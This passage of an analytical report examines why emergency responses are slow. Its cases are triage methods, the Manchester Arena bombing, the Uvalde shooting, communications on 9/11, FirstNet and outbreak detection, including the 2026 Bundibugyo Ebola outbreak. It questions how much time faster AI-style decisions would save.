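START's error rate varies widely between studies. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes an American study of 100 patients in which START rated 33% as less urgent than they were and 12% as more urgent. After a real train crash, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, START missed no critical patients but rated many others too high. The finding that it missed no critical patients is weak, because its margin of error is so wide that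 it fits a crash with only two such patients. First responders did better in the exercises covered by *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, rating about 84% of casualties correctly, 13% too high and 4% too low. Rating people too low delays urgent treatment, while rating them too high fills ambulances and operating theatres with patients who could have waited.

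In 2023 NHS England introduced the *Ten Second Triage tool* for the first minutes of an incident (NHS England, 2023). The responder first checks who can walk and gives those people the lowest priority, P3. If someone is bleeding severely, the responder stops the bleeding with pressure, packing or a tourniquet and gives them the highest priority, P1. People who can talk are P1 if they have a penetrating wound to the torso and P2 if not. People who are breathing but can't talk are P1, and the responder turns them on their side. Responders don't have to count breaths or take a pulse, so police officers and firefighters can use the method too.

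*The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool on 37 simulated casualties with 55 police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff. Teams using it sorted everyone in 5 to 8 minutes. An ambulance team using NHS England's Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT), which includes measuring breathing and heart rates, took 25 minutes. Both methods were right about 80% of the time. The last casualty in need of life-saving treatment received it after 23 minutes with MITT and after roughly 3 to 7 minutes with the Ten Second Triage Tool. The comparison is lopsided because only one team used MITT on its own, and that team had 15 minutes of training instead of 30.

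Park and colleagues calculated the average of 10 seconds per casualty by dividing the total time by the number of casualties, although at least ten responders were working at once. In the runs with ten responders, each responder spent about 104 seconds per casualty, including treatment and walking between casualties, if no two responders assessed the same person.

### What an instant triage decision could save

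The time needed to sort everyone is:

*time = casualties × time per casualty ÷ responders*

If four responders split 60 casualties and spend 30 seconds triaging each one, they finish in 7.5 minutes. Instant triage decisions could therefore save the last casualty at most 7.5 minutes, and the average casualty less than four. A single responder would need 30 minutes, so triage speed matters most when there are few responders.

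At the pace of the field test, four responders would take 26 minutes to deal with 60 casualties. They would spend most of that time moving between casualties and treating them. The AI triage software that researchers are developing would not shorten this work unless it also brought in more people to help.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena in England, as a concert was ending. Another 237 people were physically injured, and 111 needed hospital care. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, reconstructed the emergency response almost minute by minute.

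| Local time | Minutes after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31 p.m. | 0 | Explosion |
| 10:32 | 1 | First police officer enters the City Room |
| 10:53 | 22 | First paramedic enters |
| 10:58 | 27 | First ambulance arrives outside |
| 11:15 | 44 | Two more paramedics enter |
| 11:39 | 68 | Last living casualty leaves the City Room |
| 12:36 a.m. | 125 | First fire engine arrives |
| 2:50 | 259 | Last casualties leave for hospital |

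The 7.5 minutes in the example is about a third of the wait for the first paramedic and 3% of the time until the last casualties left for hospital.

Part of the wait was resource delay. Only seven of the region's 319 ambulance service vehicles were free to leave immediately, because ambulances in Britain normally go from one emergency to the next with more calls waiting. The larger failure was coordination. Under JESIP, the British emergency services' principles for working together, commanders are supposed to meet in one place and assess the danger jointly, but that night they did not meet. The transport police named a car park as the meeting point, the ambulance service sent crews to one fire station, and the fire service gathered its crews at another.

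The police duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, was initially in command. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022), the inquiry found that he quickly had too much to do, and that this affected who received information and what resources were available. At 10:47 p.m. he declared Operation Plato, the police plan for a terrorist attack that may still be moving from place to place, but he did not tell the other services. Fire and ambulance commanders learned of it about an hour and a half later. At 11:58, police operators checked who was listening on the radio channel proposed for the control rooms to talk to one another.

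Passing on the declaration would not have been enough, because the ambulance service also needed to hear that the City Room was safe enough to work in. Operation Plato divides the scene into hot, warm and cold zones, and in 2017 specialist ambulance crews could enter a warm zone but not a hot one. Armed officers had quickly established that there was no gunman in the City Room. The police commander there judged it safe for rescuers without special protection, and the first paramedic agreed, but nobody asked the commander. Shortly before 1 a.m., commanders from the three services still did not agree on which zones were dangerous.

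The fire service's two-hour absence was almost entirely coordination delay. Crews from Manchester Central Fire Station began arriving at their gathering point at 10:54 p.m., but no engine reached the arena until 12:36 a.m. The inquiry concluded that firefighters should have been in the City Room shortly after 10:45 p.m. They would have brought suitable stretchers and people trained to carry the injured out. Most responders from the other services did not notice that the firefighters were missing. The fire service's chief later called its response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective" in *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*.

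Only three paramedics worked in the City Room while casualties were there. The others treated people in a clearing area on the station concourse below. Saunders found that some commanders were unwilling to expose their staff to a risk they would have taken themselves. He did not think paramedics or firefighters were afraid to go in. No one brought stretchers up from the ambulances, so police, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured along a raised walkway and down several flights of stairs on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables.

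More time passed at the clearing area, where paramedics sorted the casualties again. Under the usual procedure, the first ambulance crews to arrive leave their vehicles to treat people, so nobody can drive patients away until more crews come. The inquiry recommended reviewing whether repeated triage is still good practice.

### Could faster help have saved lives?

The inquiry found that no response could have saved 20 of the 22 people who died. It found a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos, who was eight, could have survived, although its experts disagreed. John Atkinson, who was 28, would probably have lived if the response had been adequate.

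A member of the public tied a belt around Atkinson's right leg within six minutes of the explosion, but Atkinson kept losing blood. Jon Clasper, a surgeon on the inquiry's expert panel, thought that proper tourniquets on both legs within about 45 minutes could have saved him. Atkinson spent 46 minutes in the City Room and seven more being carried to the clearing area. His heart stopped there after another 23 minutes. The ambulance left 13 minutes after that and reached the hospital in six minutes.

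This is good evidence that the delay killed someone, but not that a slow triage decision did. With tourniquets and the training to use them, the arena's own medical contractor could have treated him without waiting for an ambulance. Additional paramedics would probably have recognised how badly he was bleeding. Triage speed mattered somewhat, because one paramedic was working alone among dozens of injured people until a minute before the 45 minutes ended. Saunders concluded that triage would have been "much more efficient" if every responder in the room had known the Ten Second method.

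Putting a patient in the wrong triage category can also delay treatment more than triaging them slowly. Lucy Jarvis, a concertgoer with severe leg and arm injuries, waited on the concourse floor for two hours after paramedics put her in a lower-priority category. When they moved her to the highest, they took her to an ambulance immediately. She later had a 14-hour operation. Her condition may have worsened while she waited, so the first category was not necessarily a mistake, but someone needed to reassess her sooner.

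### The Uvalde school shooting

Help was slow to reach the injured in Manchester, and in Uvalde, Texas, armed officers stood outside two connected classrooms for more than an hour while a gunman was inside with wounded children. He entered Robb Elementary School at 11:33 a.m. on 24 May 2022 and killed 19 children and two teachers. Eleven officers were in the building within three minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024) says that police killed the gunman 77 minutes after the first officers entered. The times in the review show that 77 minutes passed from the gunman's entry, so the officers' delay may have been up to three minutes shorter.

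Five of the first officers ran toward the gunfire. Fragments hit two of them, and all five took cover. After three attempts to approach the classrooms, they started treating the gunman as a "barricaded subject", meaning someone police have surrounded and can wait out. But since the 1999 Columbine school shooting, American police training has taught officers to go in immediately, with whatever equipment they have, when a shooter can still reach victims.

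Several things should have changed the officers' minds. Within four minutes of their arrival, a dispatcher confirmed that class was in session. An officer reported that his wife, a teacher, was in one of the classrooms and had been shot. A child phoned the emergency number from inside, and dispatchers relayed the call by radio. At 12:21 p.m. the gunman fired four more shots. Officers lined up outside the doors, assumed they were locked and went to look for keys, though according to the review they may never have needed one. About 15 minutes later they had a set that worked, but they waited for a sniper and a drone to try to find the gunman through a window. They opened a door at 12:48.

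Pete Arredondo, chief of the school district's small police department, was in command under the district's policy, and the review treats him as the commander in practice. He had thrown his radios aside on the way in because he thought he would not need them. Several times he stopped officers who meant to enter, because he wanted the neighbouring classrooms emptied first in case bullets went through the walls. Emptying them took 43 minutes. No one set up a command post, and none of the leaders from other agencies effectively challenged him. Some officers who arrived later thought the gunman was already dead, or that Arredondo was in the room with him. Others believed they had to wait for shields or a specialist team. Police cars blocked the streets that ambulances needed.

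Officers lost most of the 77 minutes because of a wrong decision that no one would overrule. The first officers had chosen correctly within minutes and then abandoned the attempt. Someone who thought faster but also believed this was a standoff would have waited too. Like the commanders in Altadena, Arredondo stuck with an early view of events after new reports contradicted it. A system that combined the emergency calls, the gunshots and the officer's report might have made that view harder to hold, but officers already had enough information to act.

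Attorney General Merrick Garland said that "lives would have been saved" if police had followed accepted practice, according to Education Week (2024). Calls from inside the classrooms show that some victims were alive well after the first shots.

### Doctors inside the Bataclan

On 13 November 2015, gunmen killed 90 people at the Bataclan theatre in Paris, in one of several attacks that night. French specialist police teams include doctors, and two of these doctors, Matthieu Langlois and Denis Safran, went in with the police and sorted casualties while officers were still searching for the attackers. According to the Manchester Arena Inquiry, they applied tourniquets to 15 people and packed or compressed the wounds of another 15. All the casualties were out of the theatre before police had dealt with the last attackers.

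The French doctors worked inside the danger zone and did not have to wait for commanders to declare it safe. They also aimed to get people to hospital quickly, so patients stopped at the edge of the zone, and again at a collection point farther back, only if they needed treatment to survive the journey.

Responders in Paris still made triage errors. Park and colleagues cite an analysis that found they tended to give too low a priority to people with penetrating torso wounds and too high a priority to people with bleeding that they could compress. This is one reason Ten Second Triage has a separate question about torso wounds. The wounded also still had to wait for the doctors, who came with specialist police rather than with the first patrols.

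Saunders initially hoped Britain could copy the French system, but the evidence made him more cautious. Local armed patrols usually respond first in Britain, and there are too many of them to put a doctor in each. Specialist police normally arrive later than specialist paramedics. Britain also has fewer doctors trained for this work. He recommended that counter-terrorism police study the idea further, perhaps for places or events that are likely targets.

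### Choosing a hospital

Getting people away from the scene quickly can move the delay to the nearest hospital. After the 2017 shooting at a music festival in Las Vegas, many of the injured went to hospital in private cars. Sunrise Hospital took in about 200 people, roughly twice as many as the region's highest-level trauma centre.

Suppose 24 people each need a two-hour operation, and three hospitals have four surgical teams each. If each hospital receives eight patients, the last operations start after two hours. If 16 patients go to the nearest hospital and four to each of the others, the last four patients at the nearest hospital wait six hours, while the teams elsewhere finish after two. Splitting the patients evenly would shorten the longest wait by four hours, far more than an instant triage decision could. But whoever assigns patients to hospitals needs to know which teams are free,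 and cannot control where people go if they arrive by car.

In Manchester, the ambulance service had a draft plan for distributing patients, and almost every patient went to a suitable hospital whose staff were ready for them. As a result, patients spent longer at the scene. Some countries, including France, send patients as soon as a vehicle is available and put less emphasis on preparing the hospital first. The inquiry did not decide which approach is better. Someone with internal bleeding that only a surgeon can stop is in danger if they wait a long time on a station floor, or if they are taken quickly to a hospital where no surgeon is free.

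### The first ten minutes

A few minutes can matter more in a mass-casualty incident than in most of the other emergencies described so far. Clasper told the inquiry that the best chance of stopping severe bleeding is in the first ten minutes, though later treatment can still help. Park and colleagues go further, writing that people who need someone to stop external bleeding or open their airway are unlikely to survive unless this happens within the first few minutes. If they are right, the 7.5 minutes of sorting in the example could be fatal for the last person in line, so a method that cuts it to 2.5 minutes is worth having.

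But a decision helps only if someone is there to carry it out. When the Boston Marathon was bombed in 2013, doctors and nurses were already working in a medical tent near the finish line, and several major trauma centres were close by. Three people died at the scene, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The bombs were much smaller than the one in Manchester, so we can't tell from the comparison how many people the medical staff saved.

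In Manchester, police officers and members of the public were beside the injured almost immediately, but few knew how to treat severe wounds or had the equipment. The inquiry therefore recommended trauma training for police, first-aid kits with tourniquets in public places, and wider teaching of how to stop bleeding and open an airway. It also supported having armed officers who enter the scene of an attack drop bags of supplies on their way in for bystanders to use.

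In the field test, two teams of ten trained police officers treated every simulated casualty who needed life-saving help, one within about three minutes and the other within about five and a half. The officers all arrived together, faced no real danger and had the equipment they needed, so a real response would be slower. But even if they had taken three times as long, they would have finished before the first paramedic entered the City Room.

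## Why could rescuers not talk to each other on 11 September 2001, and has that been fixed?

In Manchester and Uvalde, some responders had information that others urgently needed and did not get. The best-known American case of this is the attack on the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001, when hijackers flew airliners into the two 110-storey towers and both collapsed. The dead included 343 firefighters and 60 police officers. Many people blame incompatible radios. *How 9/11 Changed Me and First Responder Communications*, a NIST bulletin, calls them a factor in the failure to evacuate those firefighters.

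Two federal investigations support only part of that explanation. Their findings appear in *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, and in Lawson and Vettori's *The Emergency Response Operations* (NIST, 2005). About 160 of the 343 firefighters who died were outside the towers, and those inside the South Tower had no warning that it would collapse. Radio problems mattered most in the North Tower, where responders had 29 minutes to get out after the South Tower fell.

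| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 a.m. | First plane hits the North Tower |
| 8:54 | Someone presses one of two buttons on the North Tower's radio repeater console |
| 8:57 | By now, fire chiefs have ordered both towers evacuated |
| 9:03 | Second plane hits the South Tower |
| 9:05 | Chiefs test the repeater and conclude that it does not work |
| 9:59 | South Tower collapses |
| 10:00 | By now, fire and police commanders have ordered responders out of the North Tower |
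| 10:08 | Police helicopter pilot doubts that the North Tower will last much longer |
| 10:28 | North Tower collapses |

### What failed in the North Tower

Firefighters carried low-power radios that sent signals directly to one another, and the tower's steel and concrete floors blocked many of those signals. The fire department knew about the problem from the 1993 bombing of the same complex. In 1994 the Port Authority, which owned the towers, installed a repeater, a device that receives a weak signal and retransmits it at higher power on another frequency. The Port Authority recommended leaving it on all the time, but the fire department asked for it to stay off until needed because it could interfere with other fire operations nearby.

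Someone therefore had to switch the repeater on during the emergency, using a console in the lobby. The first button let firefighters' portable radios use the repeater. A second button let the console's handset transmit, but nobody pressed it. When the chiefs tested the system at 9:05, the one holding the handset could not transmit. He also could not hear a colleague calling on a portable radio, perhaps because the volume was down. The chiefs decided not to use the repeater, although recordings later showed that it had been working, and crews in the North Tower stayed on their usual channel, tactical 1.

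This mistake probably made communication worse for 54 minutes, but it may not have affected the evacuation. Lawson and Vettori conclude from the recordings that the repeater failed when the South Tower fell at 9:59. If crews had been relying on it, they would have lost their main channel just as commanders were ordering them out, and would have needed time to notice and switch. The Commission, however, said it did not know whether the repeater still worked after the collapse.

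Tactical 1 was also overcrowded. So many units tried to talk at once that their transmissions overlapped, and chiefs often got no reply when they called a company. Lawson and Vettori measured the same problem on other channels by scoring each recorded message from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (perfectly readable). On the police special operations channel, the share of messages scoring below 3 rose from zero in the 20 minutes before the first plane hit to 45% in the 20 minutes after. Across the fire department and the two police forces, they estimate that a third to a half of messages were unreadable or incomplete. They had no recording of tactical 1, which may have been worse.

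The chiefs in the lobby could not see the fires 80 or more floors above them, but police helicopter pilots could. One chief told the Commission that people watching television knew more than he did. The fire department's main communications van, which could listen to the helicopters' channel, was out for repairs, and the backup van could not listen to that channel. A pilot gave a warning at 10:08, 20 minutes before the North Tower fell, but fire chiefs did not receive it.

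The Commission cautions against making too much of the missing helicopter reports, because no pilot predicted either collapse before the South Tower fell. A fire department boat on the Hudson River immediately reported that collapse on the department's dispatch channel, but nobody at the site seems to have received the message, because crews had abandoned every fire command post. Compatible police and fire radios would not have helped this message get through, since the boat and the command posts belonged to the same department.

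### The evacuation order

Within a minute of the South Tower's collapse, a fire chief leaving the North Tower lobby ordered all units out, although he did not know what had happened. Other chiefs repeated the order. Most of these messages did not mention that the other tower had fallen, and the chiefs did not use the department's procedure for an imminent collapse, which includes constantly repeating "Mayday".

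Some firefighters never heard the order by radio because their radios did not pick it up, other transmissions drowned it out, they were on the wrong channel, or they had come in off duty without a radio. In oral histories reported by KNKX (2005), one firefighter in the North Tower heard the warning "clear as day", while another heard nothing and left on intuition. Lawson and Vettori's team interviewed 15 surviving firefighters who had gone upstairs in the tower with radios, and eight of them had heard the order by radio.

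The Commission found that at most 32 of the fire companies sent to the tower were inside it, and that at least 24 of those got the order, by radio or from other responders. The two findings are compatible, because a company could receive the order if one member heard it or a police officer passed it on. Many of the firefighters who got it died anyway. Some stopped to help people who could not walk, some waited for separated colleagues, and some did not hurry. By 10:24 about five companies had reached the lobby, where they stood for more than a minute because no chief was there to tell them what to do.

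The Commission concluded that the failure of the fire department's radios contributed to the deaths in the North Tower but was "not the primary cause". That is a reasonable conclusion about the fire companies, but the case for blaming equipment is stronger for the Port Authority's police, because most of them could not receive the channel on which their commanders gave the order.

Hesitation took up very little of the 29 minutes. A machine that ordered the evacuation the instant the South Tower fell would have saved a minute at most. An earlier order could have saved far more, but none of the fire chiefs at the command post thought either tower could collapse completely. An engineer near the site did, and a paramedic brought the engineer's warning to the department's highest-ranking chief at about 9:57, two minutes before the South Tower fell.

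At 9:32, a senior chief called all units in the North Tower back to the lobby, possibly because of a false report of a third plane. Once that report was disproved, other chiefs carried on with the rescue. There is no evidence that any unit returned to the lobby.

### The missing joint command

New York had rules for deciding who was in charge. A 1994 agreement put the fire department in command at fires, but it also said that members of each department would take orders only through their own superiors. In July 2001 the mayor issued a directive naming a lead agency for each type of emergency. The Commission found that the police and fire departments each still considered themselves independent.

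On 11 September, the fire and police departments set up separate command posts and did not exchange liaison officers until after the North Tower fell. One police post was close enough to the main fire command post for an officer to walk between them. Rudolph Giuliani, then mayor, later defended the separation, arguing that fire commanders needed to see the towers while police commanders needed landlines to protect the rest of the city. Lawson and Vettori see merit in this, but note that the posts had no common means of communicating.

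The city's Office of Emergency Management was supposed to bring the departments together. Its headquarters was in another building in the complex, and staff evacuated it at about 9:30, before any liaison officers from other agencies had arrived. The office also had staff in both tower lobbies, where police rescue teams and fire chiefs could talk without radios. In the South Tower, a member of the office's staff made sure that a police rescue team reported to the fire chief, and the two agreed to work together. In the North Tower, fire chiefs rebuffed a similar team, and the office's staff did not intervene.

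Emergency telephone operators were also not told that fire chiefs had ordered both towers evacuated, so for about an hour after the order they often told callers to stay where they were. At 9:37 a caller on the 106th floor of the South Tower reported that a floor in the 90s was collapsing. The message reached police officers at the site 15 minutes later as "the 106th floor is crumbling", an error that better radios would not have corrected.

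### What the later remedies fix

Several remedies aim at interoperability, the ability of different agencies to exchange voice and data. Public safety officials and manufacturers began developing one of them, Project 25, in 1989. It is a set of technical standards for digital two-way radios that lets agencies buy from different companies and still talk to each other, provided the radios cover the same frequencies, have the same channels programmed in and share any encryption keys. Compatible radios could have let fire chiefs hear the helicopter pilots, but would not by themselves have carried a weak signal through dozens of floors or cleared the congestion on tactical 1.

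To deal with weak signals indoors, the New York fire department developed a more powerful radio that a battalion chief can carry upstairs to relay messages. This makes firefighters less dependent on the building's own equipment, but someone still has to carry the radio to the right floor.

Shared channels have the same name in every agency's radios, so responders from different places know which one to use to reach each other. Plain language replaces number codes whose meanings vary between departments. Since 2006 the US government has required recipients of preparedness grants to use plain language in emergencies involving several agencies. Plain language makes an evacuation order easier to understand, but the person giving the order must also know and state the reason for it.

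SAFECOM, a federal programme for emergency communications, treats technology as only one of five parts of interoperability, alongside governance, agreed procedures, training and exercises, and regular use. Governance means settling in advance who may use a shared system, who pays for it and who decides during an emergency. Governance comes closest to addressing the lack of a joint command in 2001, but a planning model cannot require one department to take orders from another.

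### FirstNet

FirstNet is a national mobile broadband network for emergency services. A 2012 law created the First Responder Network Authority to oversee it, and in 2017 AT&T won a 25-year contract to build and run it. FirstNet carries calls, maps and video. It also gives responders priority when the network is busy, which addresses the overloaded phone lines of 2001. Many responders still use ordinary radios for urgent conversations, partly because radios can reach each other directly when a phone tower is down.

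In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that AT&T was broadly on schedule. But it also found that the Authority had no reliable master schedule for checking AT&T's work, and too little information on whether users were satisfied.

The Commerce Department's inspector general was harsher, according to *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Auditors found that the service was not sufficiently available during the 2023 Maui wildfires, that few local responders subscribed, and that senior officials at the Authority had tried to interfere with audits. Maui's fire chief, Brad Ventura, has since written that his department is now adopting FirstNet devices but was not using them at the time. A more reliable network would therefore not have connected his crews during the fire.

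FirstNet also shares much of its infrastructure with AT&T's commercial network. In February 2024 a configuration error disrupted AT&T's mobile service across the United States for at least 12 hours. FirstNet users lost service too, though AT&T restored theirs first. That September, Hurricane Helene cut power and fibre-optic lines in western North Carolina, and AT&T had to bring in portable cell sites. Priority on the network does not help when the nearest tower has no power or connection. The Authority's board has since cleared orders for 220 new cell sites (Neenan, 2026).

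The Authority will expire in February 2027 unless Congress renews it. GAO warned in 2022 that Congress needed to act to keep the network running without interruption. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the Authority through fiscal year 2037, but by mid-November senators had not taken up that bill or introduced their own. The House bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, which would leave the next Congress only weeks to act.

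Mollenkamp describes a dispute over who should control the network. The House bill would remove the Authority's independent status and require another Commerce Department agency to approve many of its decisions. Supporters see this as an answer to the inspector general's findings. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, objects that the bill would take power from a board that must include three people with public safety experience. The bill would raise that number to five. The National League of Cities supports the bill but does not want the changes to disrupt daily operations.

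### Do agencies use shared radios when they have them?

The South Tower is the closest thing to a direct test from 2001, although it involved only the fire department. For the first 15 minutes, Battalion Chief Orio Palmer, the senior chief in the lobby and a ladder company communicated well using the repeater. Lawson and Vettori found clear exchanges between the lobby and firefighters 40 or more floors up. But most units that entered the tower never used the repeater channel, and from about 9:21 the lobby chief was no longer using it either, so Palmer could not reach him. Palmer probably knew the system better than most of his colleagues, having written an article about repeaters for the department's magazine in 1998.

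In Manchester in 2017, the emergency services all had radios on the same national network, but their commanders still failed to set up a joint command. During the Eaton fire, agencies had incompatible software, but commanders had also misjudged which way the fire was heading.

At the Pentagon, which hijackers also attacked on 11 September, agencies coordinated well despite poor communications. Mobile phones were of little use, and radio channels were initially overloaded. But local, state and federal agencies had trained together and worked under a single incident commander. He ordered people out of the damaged area at 9:55, two minutes before part of the building collapsed, and no responder was hurt. The Pentagon was a much easier site because the commander could see the damage from his post and crews did not have to climb a thousand feet of stairs. The Commission nevertheless credits the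 joint command and the trust between agencies for much of the success.

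## Why are disease outbreaks recognised and answered late?

An epidemic usually gives officials weeks to respond, compared with the 29 minutes that rescuers had to leave the North Tower, but most of that time often passes before anyone knows there is an outbreak. A new disease can look like a common one, patients may stay at home, and a laboratory has to identify the cause. Meanwhile, patients infect others, so the outbreak has grown by the time the response starts.

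### The 7-1-7 target

About half the world's countries have adopted or are moving toward a target called 7-1-7, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). The target allows 7 days to detect an outbreak after it starts, 1 day to notify the responsible health authority, and 7 more days to complete the early response.

For a disease that is not normally present, the outbreak starts when the first linked patient develops symptoms. Detection is the day any source first records the event, even if nobody knows the cause. The early response consists of seven actions:

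1. Start an investigation or send a team.
2. Analyse who is affected and assess the risk.
3. Confirm the cause in a laboratory.
4. Begin treatment and infection control in health facilities.
5. Begin protective measures in the community, such as vaccination.
6. Start informing and involving the public.
7. Set up a way to coordinate the response.

Three publications report how often countries meet the 7-1-7 target. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviews events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *From 18 countries to yours* (7-1-7 Alliance, 2025) covers a larger group of countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers Thailand.

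| Outbreaks reviewed | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 events in five countries | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 148 outbreaks in 18 countries | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| 1,435 events in Thailand | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

In the five countries, the median was 6 days to detect an event, 0 to notify the authorities and 8 to complete the response. The longest times were 157 days to detect and 72 to respond. Health authorities took the first action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but in about half they had not finished the last action a week later.

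These figures probably overstate the countries' performance, because the countries assessed themselves. Bochner and colleagues also let them choose which events to review, and in Thailand only 58% of events had all the dates needed to judge whether the whole target was met. Investigators who miss the earliest patients will also date the start of an outbreak too late, and so record a shorter detection time than the true one.

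### What holds countries back

The 7-1-7 Alliance also found 505 bottlenecks that caused delays in the 148 outbreaks. The most common was a lack of resources for the early response, which affected 30% of outbreaks. Health workers had not suspected the disease in 28%, and laboratory confirmation caused delay in 27%. These bottlenecks include resource delay and sensing delay, and a laboratory without the right test causes both.

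These results count against the idea that poor coordination is the main cause of late responses to outbreaks. In the five-country study, only 23 of 129 bottlenecks were reporting failures or fell into a category that mentions coordination or collaboration. But the studies counted bottlenecks without measuring how many days each one added. Some shortages may also have been coordination problems, for instance if the money existed but nobody had permission to spend it. Bochner and colleagues cite a fund in Nigeria that gave investigators quick access to money and cut the median time to respond from 6 days to 2. Pandemic bonds, which pay out when an outbreak passes set thresholds, were another attempt to have money ready.

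The Alliance's 2026 summary draws on 1,680 outbreaks in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia, though about 85% of them were in Thailand. In four of the five countries, people were slow to seek care. This resembles the milling that follows a warning, but it happens before any warning and delays detection.

Coordination problems made up 16% of all bottlenecks in Thailand, but 41% of those at the notification stage, when one office has to tell another. Officials also credited good coordination more than anything else when things went well. It made up 39% of the factors they said had helped, perhaps partly because coordination is their own job. Shortages of money, staff and supplies made up less than 2% of Thailand's bottlenecks. This is very different from the 18-country result, and suggests that a health system's main obstacle depends a good deal on how well equipped it already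 is.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo) declared an outbreak of Ebola disease in Ituri, a north-eastern province where armed conflict has displaced many people. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which is rare and has no licensed vaccine or specific treatment. Most Ebola tests are designed for a related virus, Zaire.

Most of the dates below come from *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026). The February date comes from genetic sequencing that the World Health Organization (WHO) announced in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).

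| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Outbreak begins |
| 24 April | A health worker develops symptoms, the earliest documented case |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about unexplained deaths in the Mongbwalu area |
| 8 May | Official alert at provincial level |
| 12–13 May | Investigators examine the deaths in the field |
| 14 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa, the capital, detects an Ebola virus other than Zaire |
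| 15 May | Sequencing identifies Bundibugyo virus, and DR Congo declares the outbreak |
| 16–17 May | WHO declares an international emergency (its documents give both dates) |

Akem and Oben count 20 days from the first documented symptoms to laboratory detection. WHO (2026) called this a four-week gap in its first report, but the dates it gave are less than three weeks apart. If the outbreak began in February, however, the virus spread for 75 to 102 days before a laboratory detected it. WHO received the alert only nine days before that detection.

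DR Congo missed the 7-day detection target by four days if the count starts from the April date, and by about two to three months if it starts from the February date.

Early Ebola disease causes fever, headache and muscle pain, and clinicians attributed some of the first cases to malaria or typhoid. Four health workers died within four days in Mongbwalu, but even that did not immediately lead to the right diagnosis. The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with its standard Ebola test, which cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, and all came back negative. Scientists in Kinshasa then used a broader test, and eight of 13 samples were positive. Abdi Mahamud, a WHO emergency official, said in Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* that without clinical suspicion and the right test, even rich countries would have been late.

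Once the result was in, the government declared the outbreak within a day. An instant decision could have saved at most that one day.

In *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence* (2026), Zabré, who works at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, puts more of the blame on coordination. Between the alert and confirmation, officials had reports of health workers' deaths, a surge in illness and people moving across the border, but nobody combined them quickly enough. Combining them might have persuaded someone to send samples to Kinshasa sooner. That could have saved several days, which matters in a growing outbreak, but not the two or three months before the alert. Zabré does not say what would have happened if officials had used the data system he proposes.

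### The warnings in March and April

At least one surveillance network had recorded suspicious illnesses in the region before May. BEACON, a network based at Boston University, uses AI to help find reports of possible outbreaks in local media and official statements. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, list four cases or clusters that it published:

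- On 9 March, a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, the province south of Ituri. The health ministry acknowledged the case but never published the test results.
- On 10 March, a death in Kasaï province, with similar symptoms in other villagers. An Ebola test was reportedly negative.
- On 30 March, an unexplained illness in Burundi, near the border with DR Congo. It eventually affected 35 people, five of whom died. Tests for more than 200 disease-causing organisms were negative.
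- On 22 April, three suspected cases of haemorrhagic fever in South Sudan. Initial tests for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever were negative.

None of the four has a publicly reported cause. Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak. Kasaï is far from Ituri, and more common diseases usually explain reports like these. They add that the region often has clusters that nobody diagnoses, and that the Ituri cluster was unusual only because it kept growing.

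BEACON had therefore detected the kind of event that needed investigating, in some cases two months before the declaration, but it could not collect blood or run a broader test. If a sample from every suspicious case that tested negative for Ebola had automatically gone to a laboratory able to look for related viruses, the laboratory might have found Bundibugyo virus earlier, provided that one of these patients had it. This rule would also use laboratory time and transport on many patients who had other illnesses.

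### The same virus in Uganda

Uganda confirmed its first case on the day DR Congo declared its outbreak. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* that Uganda met the whole 7-1-7 target. The first infected traveller had crossed the border on 8 May. On 14 May a community leader alerted the head of the health service, and within two days officials completed all the early response actions. They appointed an incident commander within three hours of confirming the case.

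By 8 July Uganda had 20 cases, 15 from DR Congo and only five from spread inside the country. As of late August, it had had no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

Uganda had dealt with repeated Ebola outbreaks over two decades, and had trained teams, mobile laboratories and stocks of supplies. It was slower in 2022, when it took 46 days to detect an Ebola outbreak and nine to respond, according to Resolve to Save Lives, the health organisation that hosts the 7-1-7 Alliance. That outbreak had 142 confirmed cases and killed 55 people. Another in 2025 killed four. In *Epidemics Aren't Inevitable*, Tom Frieden attributes the difference to speed. He leads Resolve to Save Lives and helped devise the 7-1-7 target, so he has a stake in that explanation.

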